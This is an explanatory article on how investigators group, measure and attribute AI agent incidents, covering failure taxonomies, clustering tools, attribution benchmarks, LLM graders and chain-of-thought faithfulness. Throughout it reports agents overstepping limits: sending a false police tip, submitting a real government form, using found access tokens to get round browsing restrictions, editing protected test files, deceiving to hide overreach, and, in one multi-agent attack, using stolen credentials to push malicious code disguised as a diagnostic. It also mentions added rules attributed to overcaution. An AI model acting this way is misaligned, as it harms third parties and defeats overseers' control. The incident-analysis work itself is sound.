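Anthropic's October report lists four types of unintended behaviour. They include exploiting basic software flaws to run commands, submitting forms that the model should not have submitted, and getting around restrictions on public data, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. These types describe actions. Other features would sort the same cases differently, as three of them show:

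- **The police tip.** Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip. Its instructions banned logins, purchases and anything destructive, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, but did not rule out submitting forms.
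- **The government form.** An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.
- **The property map.** Claude Mythos 5 was trying to identify the location of a photograph and wanted to use a local government's map, but it had only a restricted ability to click through web pages. Mint describes how it found access tokens in the website's settings file and used them to fetch the data directly from the server.

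Grouping by action puts the police tip with the government form, since a model submitted a live form in both. Grouping by situation puts the government form with the property map, since in both the intended route was blocked and the model found another. The two groupings suggest different remedies. A ban on submitting forms would have covered the tip and the government form but not the map, while an instruction to stop and report when a tool fails would have covered the government form and the map but not the tip. Grouping by outcome puts all three together, because Anthropic says they had "minimal real-world impact".

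Investigators with access to the chain of thought can also group decisions by the reasons the system stated, but this works only if those reasons reflect what actually led to the decisions. With access to the model's internals, they can group decisions that had similar activations. This could group a deleted database with a cancelled booking even if the two transcripts have no words in common. But activations also reflect the subject, language and style of a text, so two decisions may have similar activations for reasons unrelated to the failure.

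### Categories built by hand

The oldest way to group problematic decisions is to read many cases, write down what went wrong in each, and turn the notes into categories with written definitions. Cemri, Pan and colleagues did this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) for systems in which several language models work on a task together. Six experts analyzed 150 transcripts. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three categories: flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the result.

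Categories are of little use if two people would file the same transcript differently, so researchers have several coders label the same cases separately and measure how well they agree. The raw rate of agreement is misleading, because coders who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders decide for each of 100 transcripts whether the agent skipped a check. Each says yes to half of them, and they agree on 80. By chance they would both say yes a quarter of the time and both say no a quarter of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, so the coders got 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

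The correction matters most for rare failures. Suppose each coder says yes to only five of the 100 transcripts and they agree on 92. Raw agreement is higher than the earlier 80, but chance agreement is now 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. The coders flagged nine transcripts between them, and only one of those was flagged by both.

Cemri and colleagues had three coders label five transcripts per round for three rounds, and report a kappa of 0.88. This is high, but it rests on few transcripts, and the coders had used the rounds to refine the definitions together. It shows that trained people can apply the categories consistently, though they could still be grouping different causes together. Cemri and colleagues warn that behaviour that looks similar can have different root causes. For example, if an agent lacks a fact that its teammate knew, the teammate may have withheld it, the agent may have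 ignored it, or the scaffolding may have dropped it.

Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is impractical, so Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply the categories. It agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.77. But LLM graders can disagree with each other. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, gave three other models the same inputs and definitions of failure, and they assigned failures to different categories. These graders received only the system's final response and the correct answer, so they couldn't see what went wrong in earlier steps.

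Several taxonomies from 2026 build on MAST and show how much categories depend on the systems they came from. In MAST's systems, agents shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private information. It compares each of its failures with the nearest one in MAST and finds that some have no counterpart and some change their meaning. For example, withholding information from teammates is a failure in a shared project, but an agent negotiating for a customer fails if it reveals the highest price she would pay. Three of MAST's categories, including the loss of conversation history, do not arise in these systems. Even within MAST's own field, one of three failures examined in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) did not fit any single MAST category.

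Grouping failures by when they appear can reveal more than grouping them by type. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy built from 3,211 failed discussions between agents on subjects ranging from medicine to finance. Many failures emerged after the agents had first seen one another's answers, and isolated mistakes in the first round were not the main problem. Agents often failed to correct errors or settled on a wrong consensus. This points to a shared condition, exposure to other agents' answers, that sorting the failures by subject would have hidden. But agents also see one another's answers in discussions that succeed, so a collection of failures alone can't show how much this exposure raises the risk.

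### Clusters built from summaries

Hand-built categories can only capture what their authors noticed. An alternative is to let similarities in the data form the groups. Anthropic's tool Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, designed for studying how people use Claude, works in these steps:

1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done.
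2. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means groups answers that lie close together.
4. A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
5. The software arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen broad themes and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

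The investigator chooses the number of groups, *k*, before running k-means. The algorithm starts with *k* points as centres, assigns every case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between the cases and their centres.

This can go wrong, for example, with five cases whose embeddings are single numbers: 1, 2, 9, 10 and 30. Most people would see two pairs and an outlier. With *k* = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 9, the algorithm settles on {1, 2} and {9, 10, 30}. With starting centres at 1 and 30, it settles on {1, 2, 9, 10} and {30}. An analyst who tried both starts would keep the second result because its sum of squares is smaller, 65 against about 281, even though it merges the two pairs. Separating both pairs and the outlier requires *k* = 3.

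In density-based clustering, the analyst chooses a radius and a minimum number of cases, rather than the number of groups. A case with at least that many cases within the radius, including itself, is a core case. Core cases within the radius of each other go in the same group, along with any other cases within the radius of a core case. The rest belong to no group. With a radius of 2 and a minimum of two cases, the example splits into {1, 2} and {9, 10}, and 30 is left over. This usually suits an investigator, because a unique failure should not have to join a group. But a radius that suits a tight group may break up a looser one, and a chain of in-between cases can link two largely unrelated groups. Someone should also read the ungrouped cases, because the worst incident may be the only one of its kind.

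Analysts often check the result with the silhouette score. For each case, *a* is its average distance to the other cases in its own group, and *b* is its average distance to the cases in the nearest other group:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the case lies closer to another group than to its own. If the groups are {1, 2} and {9, 10}, the case at 2 has *a* = 1 and *b* = 7.5, so its score is 0.87.

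The analyst can also check whether the groups persist when the data changes slightly. She draws a new random sample from the cases, clusters it, and finds the new group that best matches each old one. She measures their overlap by dividing the number of cases in both groups by the number in at least one. If the old group has 48 cases, the new one has 50 and they share 42, the overlap is 42/56, or 0.75. She should also repeat the summaries with different wording or a different model. Groups that don't reappear when another model writes the summaries probably reflect the way the first model writes.

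A grouping can pass both checks and still sort cases by subject instead of cause. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, and it recovered the subjects with 94% accuracy, against 5% for guessing, which is strong evidence that it can sort conversations by subject. Suppose three agents delete a database named `orders_test`, a folder named `tmp_invoices` and a cloud disk named `scratch2`, all of them in daily use. Sorting by subject would put these failures under databases, files and cloud storage, alongside unrelated cases, even though all three involve a name that suggests the contents are disposable.

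*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which studies how well language models coordinate on puzzles, shows something like this. The researchers clustered descriptions of failures into 16 themes. Three of the themes look like a single failure split up by puzzle, that of taking something for granted without checking it. Assuming correct mappings without checking comes mostly from a cipher puzzle, assuming pairs without validation mostly from a number puzzle, and failing to confirm weights mostly from a graph puzzle. The researchers dealt with this by mapping the 16 themes to four stages of collaboration, which put all three under the same stage.

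An investigator can also change the question in Clio's first step, so that the summarising model describes the obstacle the agent met just before the violation instead of the task. The decisions will then be grouped by obstacle, but each summary will already contain a guess about what mattered. A model that tends to attribute violations to unclear instructions will produce a large cluster for that obstacle, even if other obstacles mattered more.

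Clio is unsuitable for finding rare failures because, to protect users' privacy, it discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. With that minimum, if Clio split 60 similar violations into groups of 40 and 20, it would discard both. Clio works better for large patterns that are invisible in single conversations, such as a network of automated accounts that Anthropic caught using Claude to write search-engine spam.

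Transluce's tool, Docent, is closer to what an incident investigator needs. In an example from *Docent Agent*, an LLM grader identifies the decisive failure in each transcript. The tool then clusters these failures and splits each cluster again until the categories are specific enough for the developer to act on. *A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior* describes analysis plans, which Transluce added later. These plans record every step that filtered or grouped the data, and a model's claims about a transcript come with citations to specific items in it. A reader who doubts a cluster can check which transcripts are in it and why.

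### Searching for high failure rates

Clustering the failures reveals what they have in common, but successful runs may share it. Slice discovery therefore searches all the runs for subgroups, or slices, in which failures are unusually frequent. The simplest version describes each run by a list of features, such as the model version, the tools and the type of task, and calculates the failure rate for every combination. Other versions use embeddings to find the subgroups, which helps when nobody recorded the relevant feature.

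Suppose a developer tests a coding agent in 10,000 runs. In 60 of them, the agent edits test files that it had orders to leave alone. The search turns up this pattern:

| Task | Runs | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 3,000 | 48 | 1.6% |
| Possible | 7,000 | 12 | 0.17% |
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |

The violation rate is about nine times as high on impossible tasks as on other tasks. Without the total number of tasks of each kind, the developer would know only that 80% of the violations happened on impossible tasks, which would not show a higher rate if 80% of all tasks were impossible.

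Chance is an unlikely explanation. If impossibility made no difference, about 18 of the 60 violations would fall on impossible tasks, give or take three or four, but 48 did. This assumes the violations are independent. The evidence would be much weaker if 40 of them came from repeated runs of one broken task, or if the agents had copied each other through a message board.

The search can also produce false patterns. With ten yes-or-no features, each of which a slice can require, exclude or ignore, there are 59,048 possible slices, many of them tiny. Even if violations were spread at random, about one in nine slices of 20 runs would contain at least one, giving a violation rate of at least 5%, which is higher than the rate for impossible tasks. A simple safeguard is to search half of the runs and check the result on the other half. If the pattern holds, the second half should have around 24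 violations in 1,500 impossible tasks and 6 in 3,500 possible ones.

Even a pattern that passes this check doesn't prove that impossible tasks cause violations. Suppose the developer now also separates the runs by length:

| Task | Long runs | Violations | Short runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 2,400 | 48 (2%) | 600 | 0 |
| Possible | 600 | 12 (2%) | 6,400 | 0 |

Among runs of the same length, violations are as common on possible tasks as on impossible ones. The developer may have given a larger budget to a batch of tasks that happened to contain most of the impossible ones. Run length would then be a confounder, a separate factor that creates a misleading link between impossibility and violations, and fixing the impossible tasks would not reduce violations.

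Alternatively, agents may keep working on impossible tasks because they never find a solution, and longer runs give them more chances to break a rule. Impossibility would then cause violations by making runs longer, and fixing the tasks would help a great deal. Both explanations produce the same table. To choose between them, the developer has to know how the budgets were set or rerun the tasks with one condition changed.

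How people look for violations can also distort the rates. If reviewers read failed runs closely and skim successful ones, they will find more violations on impossible tasks than on possible ones, even if the agents break rules equally often on both.

An impossible task is not enough to produce a violation, since the agent edited no test files in 98.4% of the runs with impossible tasks. The 12 violations on possible tasks may have a different cause, so an investigator should read them separately before treating all 60 as one problem.

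### METR's incidents and the agents' motives

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 incidents but doesn't give the total number of cases they came from, so it can't show how often such incidents happen. Of the 44, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR chose its 18 from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, in what it calls a quick and ad hoc review. Of the public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, and 13 of those involved Claude Mythos Preview. Companies that publish detailed accounts of their incidents will be overrepresented, so these counts don't show that Mythos Preview misbehaves more than other companies' models.

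METR charts each incident on two axes, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Each axis has four tiers, based on the level of oversight needed to catch or stop the behaviour, and a Claude Opus 4.7 grader decides where within a tier an incident belongs. Seven of the 44 incidents involve Opus 4.7 itself. Twenty-five incidents involve both overreach and deception.

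This grouping works well for comparing severity. No agent in these incidents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But two incidents that are close together on the chart can have entirely different causes. One possible shared condition is task difficulty. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to complete the task or appear to complete it. Judging how far difficulty is responsible requires knowing how often the same agents do this on easy tasks.

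When Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages from the Hugging Face attack, they combined attempts to trick the scorer directly with attempts to tamper with logs, because the classifier was especially unreliable at telling the two apart. This was better than reporting two numbers they didn't trust, but the combined number is less useful because protecting a scorer and protecting logs are different jobs.

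They also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and tag each one with its apparent reasons. An agent could have several tags:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
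| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two reasons look almost equally common when the categories may overlap. Allowing only one main reason per agent was enough to change the result for the same transcripts, with about 60% of the agents mainly after the scorer and about 30% mainly after solutions or transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags carefully. The tags also cover only agents that joined, so there is no comparison with agents that didn't.

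### Labels that assume a motive

METR's definition of overreach includes the word "knowingly", so the grader has to decide what the agent knew before classifying the incident. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic defined "agentic misalignment" as a model pursuing "its own motivation" against a user's instructions. Both definitions include a claim about why the agent acted. If an investigator later counts the cases in such a category and reports that the agents acted knowingly, she is repeating an assumption that was used to classify them.

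The same problem affects the two labels Anthropic applied to its cybersecurity incidents in September. The first, "biased reasoning", meant that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. The second, "recklessness", meant a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Disregarding evidence and misinterpreting it are different failures, just as missing the recent dates in the bookshop's listing differs from noticing them and going ahead. The label "continued after receiving evidence of a real system" would cover both without requiring a choice between them.

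People with different information or interests can label the same event differently. Anthropic called the actions in its October report "unintended". A statement from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, quoted in The Business Times, described them as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Fraud involves an intention to deceive. According to Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile commentary, Anthropic interpreted the police tip as example content the model was generating for its assignment, not an attempt to deceive anyone.

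The form's statement, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", is false on either reading. An investigator can record the case as "submitted an invented witness statement through a live form" and enter the suspected motive in a separate column, with the evidence for it. If that evidence turns out to be wrong, she can change the motive without sorting the cases again.

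## Finding the step where a run went wrong

After grouping related runs, investigators still have to find where each one went wrong. An agent usually keeps working after it makes a mistake. It may misread a number, use it for another ten steps, and only then do something noticeable. The harmful act is usually easy to find in the transcript, but the mistake that led to it can look like any other line.

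### From transcript to timeline

A transcript contains everything in order, including long outputs that made no difference. For each step, a timeline lists only the evidence the agent had, its options, what it did, and what changed as a result. The evidence should include only what had already reached the model, or the investigator will blame the agent for overlooking things it hadn't yet seen.

Suppose the bookshop's owner wanted 20 gigabytes of free space and the run took ten steps:

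| Step | New evidence | Other options | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request, and the rule about live data | | Checks the disk | Learns that it is full |
| 2 | The disk is full | Look up where the logs are | Searches a folder that no longer exists | An error message |
| 3 | The error message | | Finds the right folder | Sees the old logs |
| 4 | Size of the logs | | Lists the databases | Gets names, sizes and dates |
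| 5 | `orders_test`: 15 GB, last write today | Check what uses it | Notes that nothing has used it for months | A false note |
| 6 | | | Deletes the old logs | Frees 8 GB |
| 7 | | | Checks the disk again | Is 12 GB short |
| 8 | 12 GB still to find | Compress the cover images | Picks `orders_test` for deletion | |
| 9 | | Ask the owner, make a backup | Deletes `orders_test` | The orders are gone |
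| 10 | The deletion worked | Check that the shop still runs | Reports success | The owner suspects nothing |

The model could in principle have acted differently at every step, so the decision points worth marking are those where a realistic alternative, given the agent's tools and what it had seen, could have changed the outcome. For the loss of the orders, these are steps 5, 8 and 9. Step 10 instead helps explain why the owner had to learn of the loss from her customers.

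The timeline should also record which steps used the results of others. Step 5 used the listing from step 4, step 8 used the note from step 5, and step 9 carried out the choice. No later step depended on the failed search in step 2.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) uses a language model to draw such links automatically. In one of its examples, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19, when the correct answer was six. The retrieved table listed the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, so step 12 was correct. The error occurred at step 16, when the second agent replaced *Demon Slayer* in the top ten with the film ranked just below it.

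*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs, with AI tools helping to annotate them. Most of the runs already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure if the agents had used it. In a third of the runs, something detected the problem, but the response never removed the problem's effects.

### The decisive step

The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it formally. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected. The mistake is decisive if

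*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, they choose the earliest.

The first error in the bookshop run is at step 2, where the agent searches a folder that no longer exists, but correcting it would only have saved a few seconds. The harmful act is step 9. Correcting that step, or making a better choice at step 8, would have saved the orders. But if the agent relied on the note it wrote at step 5, a correct note would have kept it from picking `orders_test`, so that earlier step is the decisive one.

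*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also asks when a failure became inevitable. In the bookshop, that happened only at step 9, because the agent could still have changed course after step 8. Step 5 is more useful to a developer who wants the model to check its assumptions, and step 9 to an owner who wants to add a safeguard.

The definition doesn't specify how the run continues after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make step 2 decisive, because a run with no mistakes from step 2 onwards succeeds. Deng and colleagues instead ask what would happen if execution continued from the corrected state. This is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but the answer depends on what this agent would have done next, which the transcript doesn't contain.

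Suppose, as before, that the agent deleted the database because its name ended in "_test", and that the remark about disuse made no difference. The agent would then have picked the database at step 8 even if its note had been correct, so the decisive step would be step 8 instead of step 5. The transcript would be the same whether the name or the remark caused the deletion.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript alone whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. For example, they note that Cemri and colleagues often found failures to verify results in successful runs too. They want investigators to restore the agent's state at the disputed point, change only the disputed item, and let the agent continue, which is a form of resampling. An investigator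 who has only the transcript can still name a decisive step, but should present it as a hypothesis.

### How well language models find the step

Reading transcripts to find where a run went wrong is slow. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts took about 31 minutes per run to annotate runs that averaged 33 steps. Researchers have therefore tried to automate this task, which they call failure attribution.

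Zhang and colleagues built a data set called Who&When to test this. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and their runs last at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, was built by hand, and its runs last 5 to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

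The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole transcript at once, reading one step at a time until it recognised a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the transcript it thought contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was best at naming the agent (53.5% correct), while reading step by step was best at naming the exact step (14.2% correct). Random guessing would have found the step about 12% of the time on average, and reading everything at once did worse than that. On the longest transcripts, all three methods scored close to zero.

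Results from 2026 are much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted several recent models with transcripts from Who&When. Deng and colleagues used a more elaborate method, in which a model links the steps, flags suspicious ones, and traces where each came from and what it affected before choosing one. They also tested it on Who&When Pro, a newer data set. According to *ReCast* (2026), the data set's creators planted an error in each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed.

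| Study | Test | Reader | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 39% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all runs | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72% | 53% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85% | 80% |

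The rows are not strictly comparable. The percentages Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run changes a score by almost four points.

The last two rows use the same method and model, so the gap between 53% and 80% comes from the tests. The gap is even wider with simple prompting. When GLM-5.2 read whole transcripts at once, it found the right step in 18% of the Who&When runs and 70% of the Pro runs. An error planted in an otherwise sound run probably stands out more than one that came from the agents' own confusion. Planted errors can also leave clues in the files, so before testing on Pro, *BLADE* (2026) removed metadata that revealed where the errors were.

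The Pro labels have a stronger basis because somebody made the change and observed that the outcome flipped, whereas the Who&When labels record what experts believed would have happened. Even the Pro labels aren't certain, though, because agents that sometimes fail anyway will produce a few flips by chance.

Locating an error is also easier than saying what kind of error it is. On the Pro runs, Deng and colleagues' method classified the error correctly only 41% of the time. An investigator could therefore get the right step with the wrong explanation.

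A model's activations may also contain more information about the mistake than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small model, Qwen 7B, as it read the short runs. The classifier picked the right step in 48% of the runs, while the model itself named the right step in 14% with the best prompt.

### Why experts disagree

The experts who labeled the 184 runs in Who&When spent about 84 hours on them and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so the data set has one answer per run.

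In and colleagues kept the disagreements instead. Three experts independently reviewed 289 runs and marked every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, while 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts often disagreed about how the run should have gone. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept it starting by writing code.

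The same could happen in the bookshop. One reader might choose step 5 because the note was false. Another might choose step 8 because she thinks no agent should choose a database to delete based on a note, even a true one. A third might choose step 1 because he thinks the agent should have asked which databases were live before doing anything, an option the timeline doesn't list.

In and colleagues conclude that language models only seemed bad at this task because earlier tests accepted a single answer. They had models rank the suspicious steps, then compared each ranking with one based on how many experts had marked each step. On the long runs, the best single model scored 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and random rankings score 0.13. The models clearly do better than chance, but a score of 0.44 leaves plenty of room for real mistakes.

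Some of the disagreement probably arose because the experts received no guidance on what a correct run looks like and could mark as many steps as they liked. *AgentRx* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 for its labels on 170 failed runs. Investigators can agree more often if they first write down what the agent should have done. Even if their labels are consistent, they could all be wrong about what the agent would have done after a correction. If they still disagree, they can report how many of them chose each step and what action each investigator considered right.

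### When AI systems do the reading

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to work through the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, most of which were extremely long. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often directing sub-agents of their own. They used about $400,000 in free API credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could keep up with. The investigators searched the full data set for 12 kinds of behaviour but didn't have time to take in much of the final output for three of them.

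Some of the errors that came to light were plain mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while making an early version of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them as findings.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, under a title that presented it as a diagnostic test. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

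This kind of error is hard to catch because each sentence in the account may be accurate. A transcript is mostly the agent's own reasoning, so a summary that follows it closely will tend to repeat the agent's justification. Wijk and colleagues worry that their report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' deception and also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

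They also could not rule out that their analysis agents had deceived them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that read the transcripts. They suggest that reading about colluding agents could have made collusion more salient to the model. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have detected one.

The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but without AI they could not have investigated so much data in the time they had. Other investigators will face the same choice, so they need ways to check AI analysts and LLM graders.

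### Checking the graders

Like human coders, LLM graders should label the same transcripts separately, without being told the investigator's theory. A grader that can see an existing label may simply repeat it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that a model agreed with their labels for a set of safety tests in all 50 cases they sampled, but they disclose that the model could see those labels.

They also had two LLM graders count how many of 41 papers on agent failure involved changing an agent's history or state during a run. One counted 22, and the other, which applied a stricter standard, counted 13. When graders disagree this much, an investigator should tighten the definition before using the labels.

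Checking whether two graders agree can't reveal errors they both make, so planted cases are useful here too, along with harmless transcripts to measure false alarms. But the gap between 18% and 70% on the two Who&When data sets suggests that a grader may do far better on planted errors than on real failures, so real cases that experts have already settled are a harder test.

The wording of the question can also shape the finding. In November 2026, several developers accused Claude on X of sabotaging their work, in posts that Freedom Bunker collected. Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, wrote that he had Google's Gemini 4 Neon audit his code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". He said the audit found that Claude had added rules to ignore members' skin-tone preferences and had intentionally sabotaged another part of the product. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that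 Claude makes mistakes but "has not been trained to sabotage work". He blamed overcaution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it makes for itself on long tasks.

Claude may well have departed from its instructions at Keeper, but an auditor told to look for sabotage is more likely to describe any departure as sabotage. The auditor should instead be asked to list every place where the code differs from the instructions, along with any reason given in the logs, and to do the same for code that people or other models wrote. A game developer in the same dispute posted an audit of 58 policies he had blamed on Claude, and it attributed only about 40 of them to AI agents. The rest came from his teammates or from unfinished defaults.

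Using graders from different developers reduces the risk that they share a blind spot. In and colleagues found that three models from different families, queried once each, ranked the suspicious steps on long runs better than the best single model queried three times (0.50 against 0.44). But a grader from another company isn't automatically neutral. Neon came from a competitor of Anthropic, and the question was still leading.

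People should also read a random sample of the transcripts, including some the grader did not flag. When Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, the search produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real. Reading the hits exposed the false alarms but could not reveal cases the search had missed. The investigators also read some passages at random, but an analysis agent had picked out most of the passages they read.

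Even a carefully checked grader will get absolute rates wrong, but it may still be good enough for comparisons. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, all three methods often attributed the failure to the wrong agent in individual runs of Magentic-One, but each correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall.

Suppose a grader recognises 80% of the runs with a violation and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the true violation rate is 5% under one system prompt and 20% under another, the grader will report 13.5% and 24%. The first figure is nearly three times too high, but the reported difference of 10.5 points is fairly close to the true difference of 15. With recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*,

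reported difference = (*r* − *f*) × true difference

As long as *r* is greater than *f*, the grader's errors shrink a real difference but don't reverse it, and on average they don't create a difference where there is none.

This only works if the grader makes errors at the same rates in both conditions. If one prompt leads to much longer transcripts, the grader may miss more violations in them, which would make that prompt look safer than it is. The investigator should compare transcripts of similar length, shuffle the two conditions together, and hide from the grader which condition each transcript came from.

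## Reading what the model said about its reasons

At step 5 of the bookshop transcript, the model gave a reason for the deletion before acting. It wrote that nothing had used `orders_test` for months. At step 9, it might also have included a message to the owner alongside the command, such as "Removing an unused test database". Once the complaints arrive, the owner can ask at the end of the transcript why the model deleted her orders. Its answer would probably agree with the two earlier texts, but the three may not be separate pieces of evidence for the same reason.

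The model's three statements don't deserve equal weight. A model reads its own earlier text as it produces more, so the note at step 5 could have shaped the choice at step 9. The message beside the command is written for a person, and developers train models on what people like to read, so it may be tidier than the reasoning that led to the command. The model answered the owner's question after it had acted, so that answer could not have influenced the choice.

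Even the note at step 5 may have made no difference. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the fact that a model writes its reasoning before its answer doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer.

### What a written reason can show

Reasoning written before an action is most useful when it contains a plan that the agent then carries out. Wijk and colleagues report that in the Hugging Face attack, the agent that handed out hundreds of tasks had first written "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything". A specific plan followed by many matching actions is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is strong evidence that the agent had the plan, though it doesn't explain why the agent adopted it.

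A model's written remarks can also rule out ignorance as an explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on simulated hacking tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra often asked the user for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, it had noted in its chain of thought that the replies were automated, so it had not mistaken them for a person's approval.

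Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the ending "_test" influenced the deletion, and the chain of thought doesn't mention it. Let *m* be the chance that the model mentions a factor that did influence it, and assume for simplicity that it never mentions one that didn't. After the silence, the probability that the name mattered is

(1 − *m*) / (2 − *m*)

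If *m* is 90%, the probability falls from 50% to 9%. If *m* is 20%, it falls only to 44%. So the investigator needs some idea of how often models mention the things that influence them.

### Planting a hint

The most direct way to estimate *m* is to plant an influence and look for it in the reasoning:

1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. She asks again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
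3. If the model now picks C, and does so across enough runs to rule out chance, the hint influenced it.
4. She reads the reasoning from those runs and counts how often it mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a version of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A, which made the models more likely to choose A on new questions. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons for choosing A.

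Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with models trained to reason at length before answering. These models revealed that they had used a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). That paper also cites much higher figures from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found faithfulness rates of 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

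These results differ too much for an investigator to apply a value of *m* from the literature to her own case. She would have to measure *m* on the model that caused the incident, using hints that resemble the factor she suspects.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

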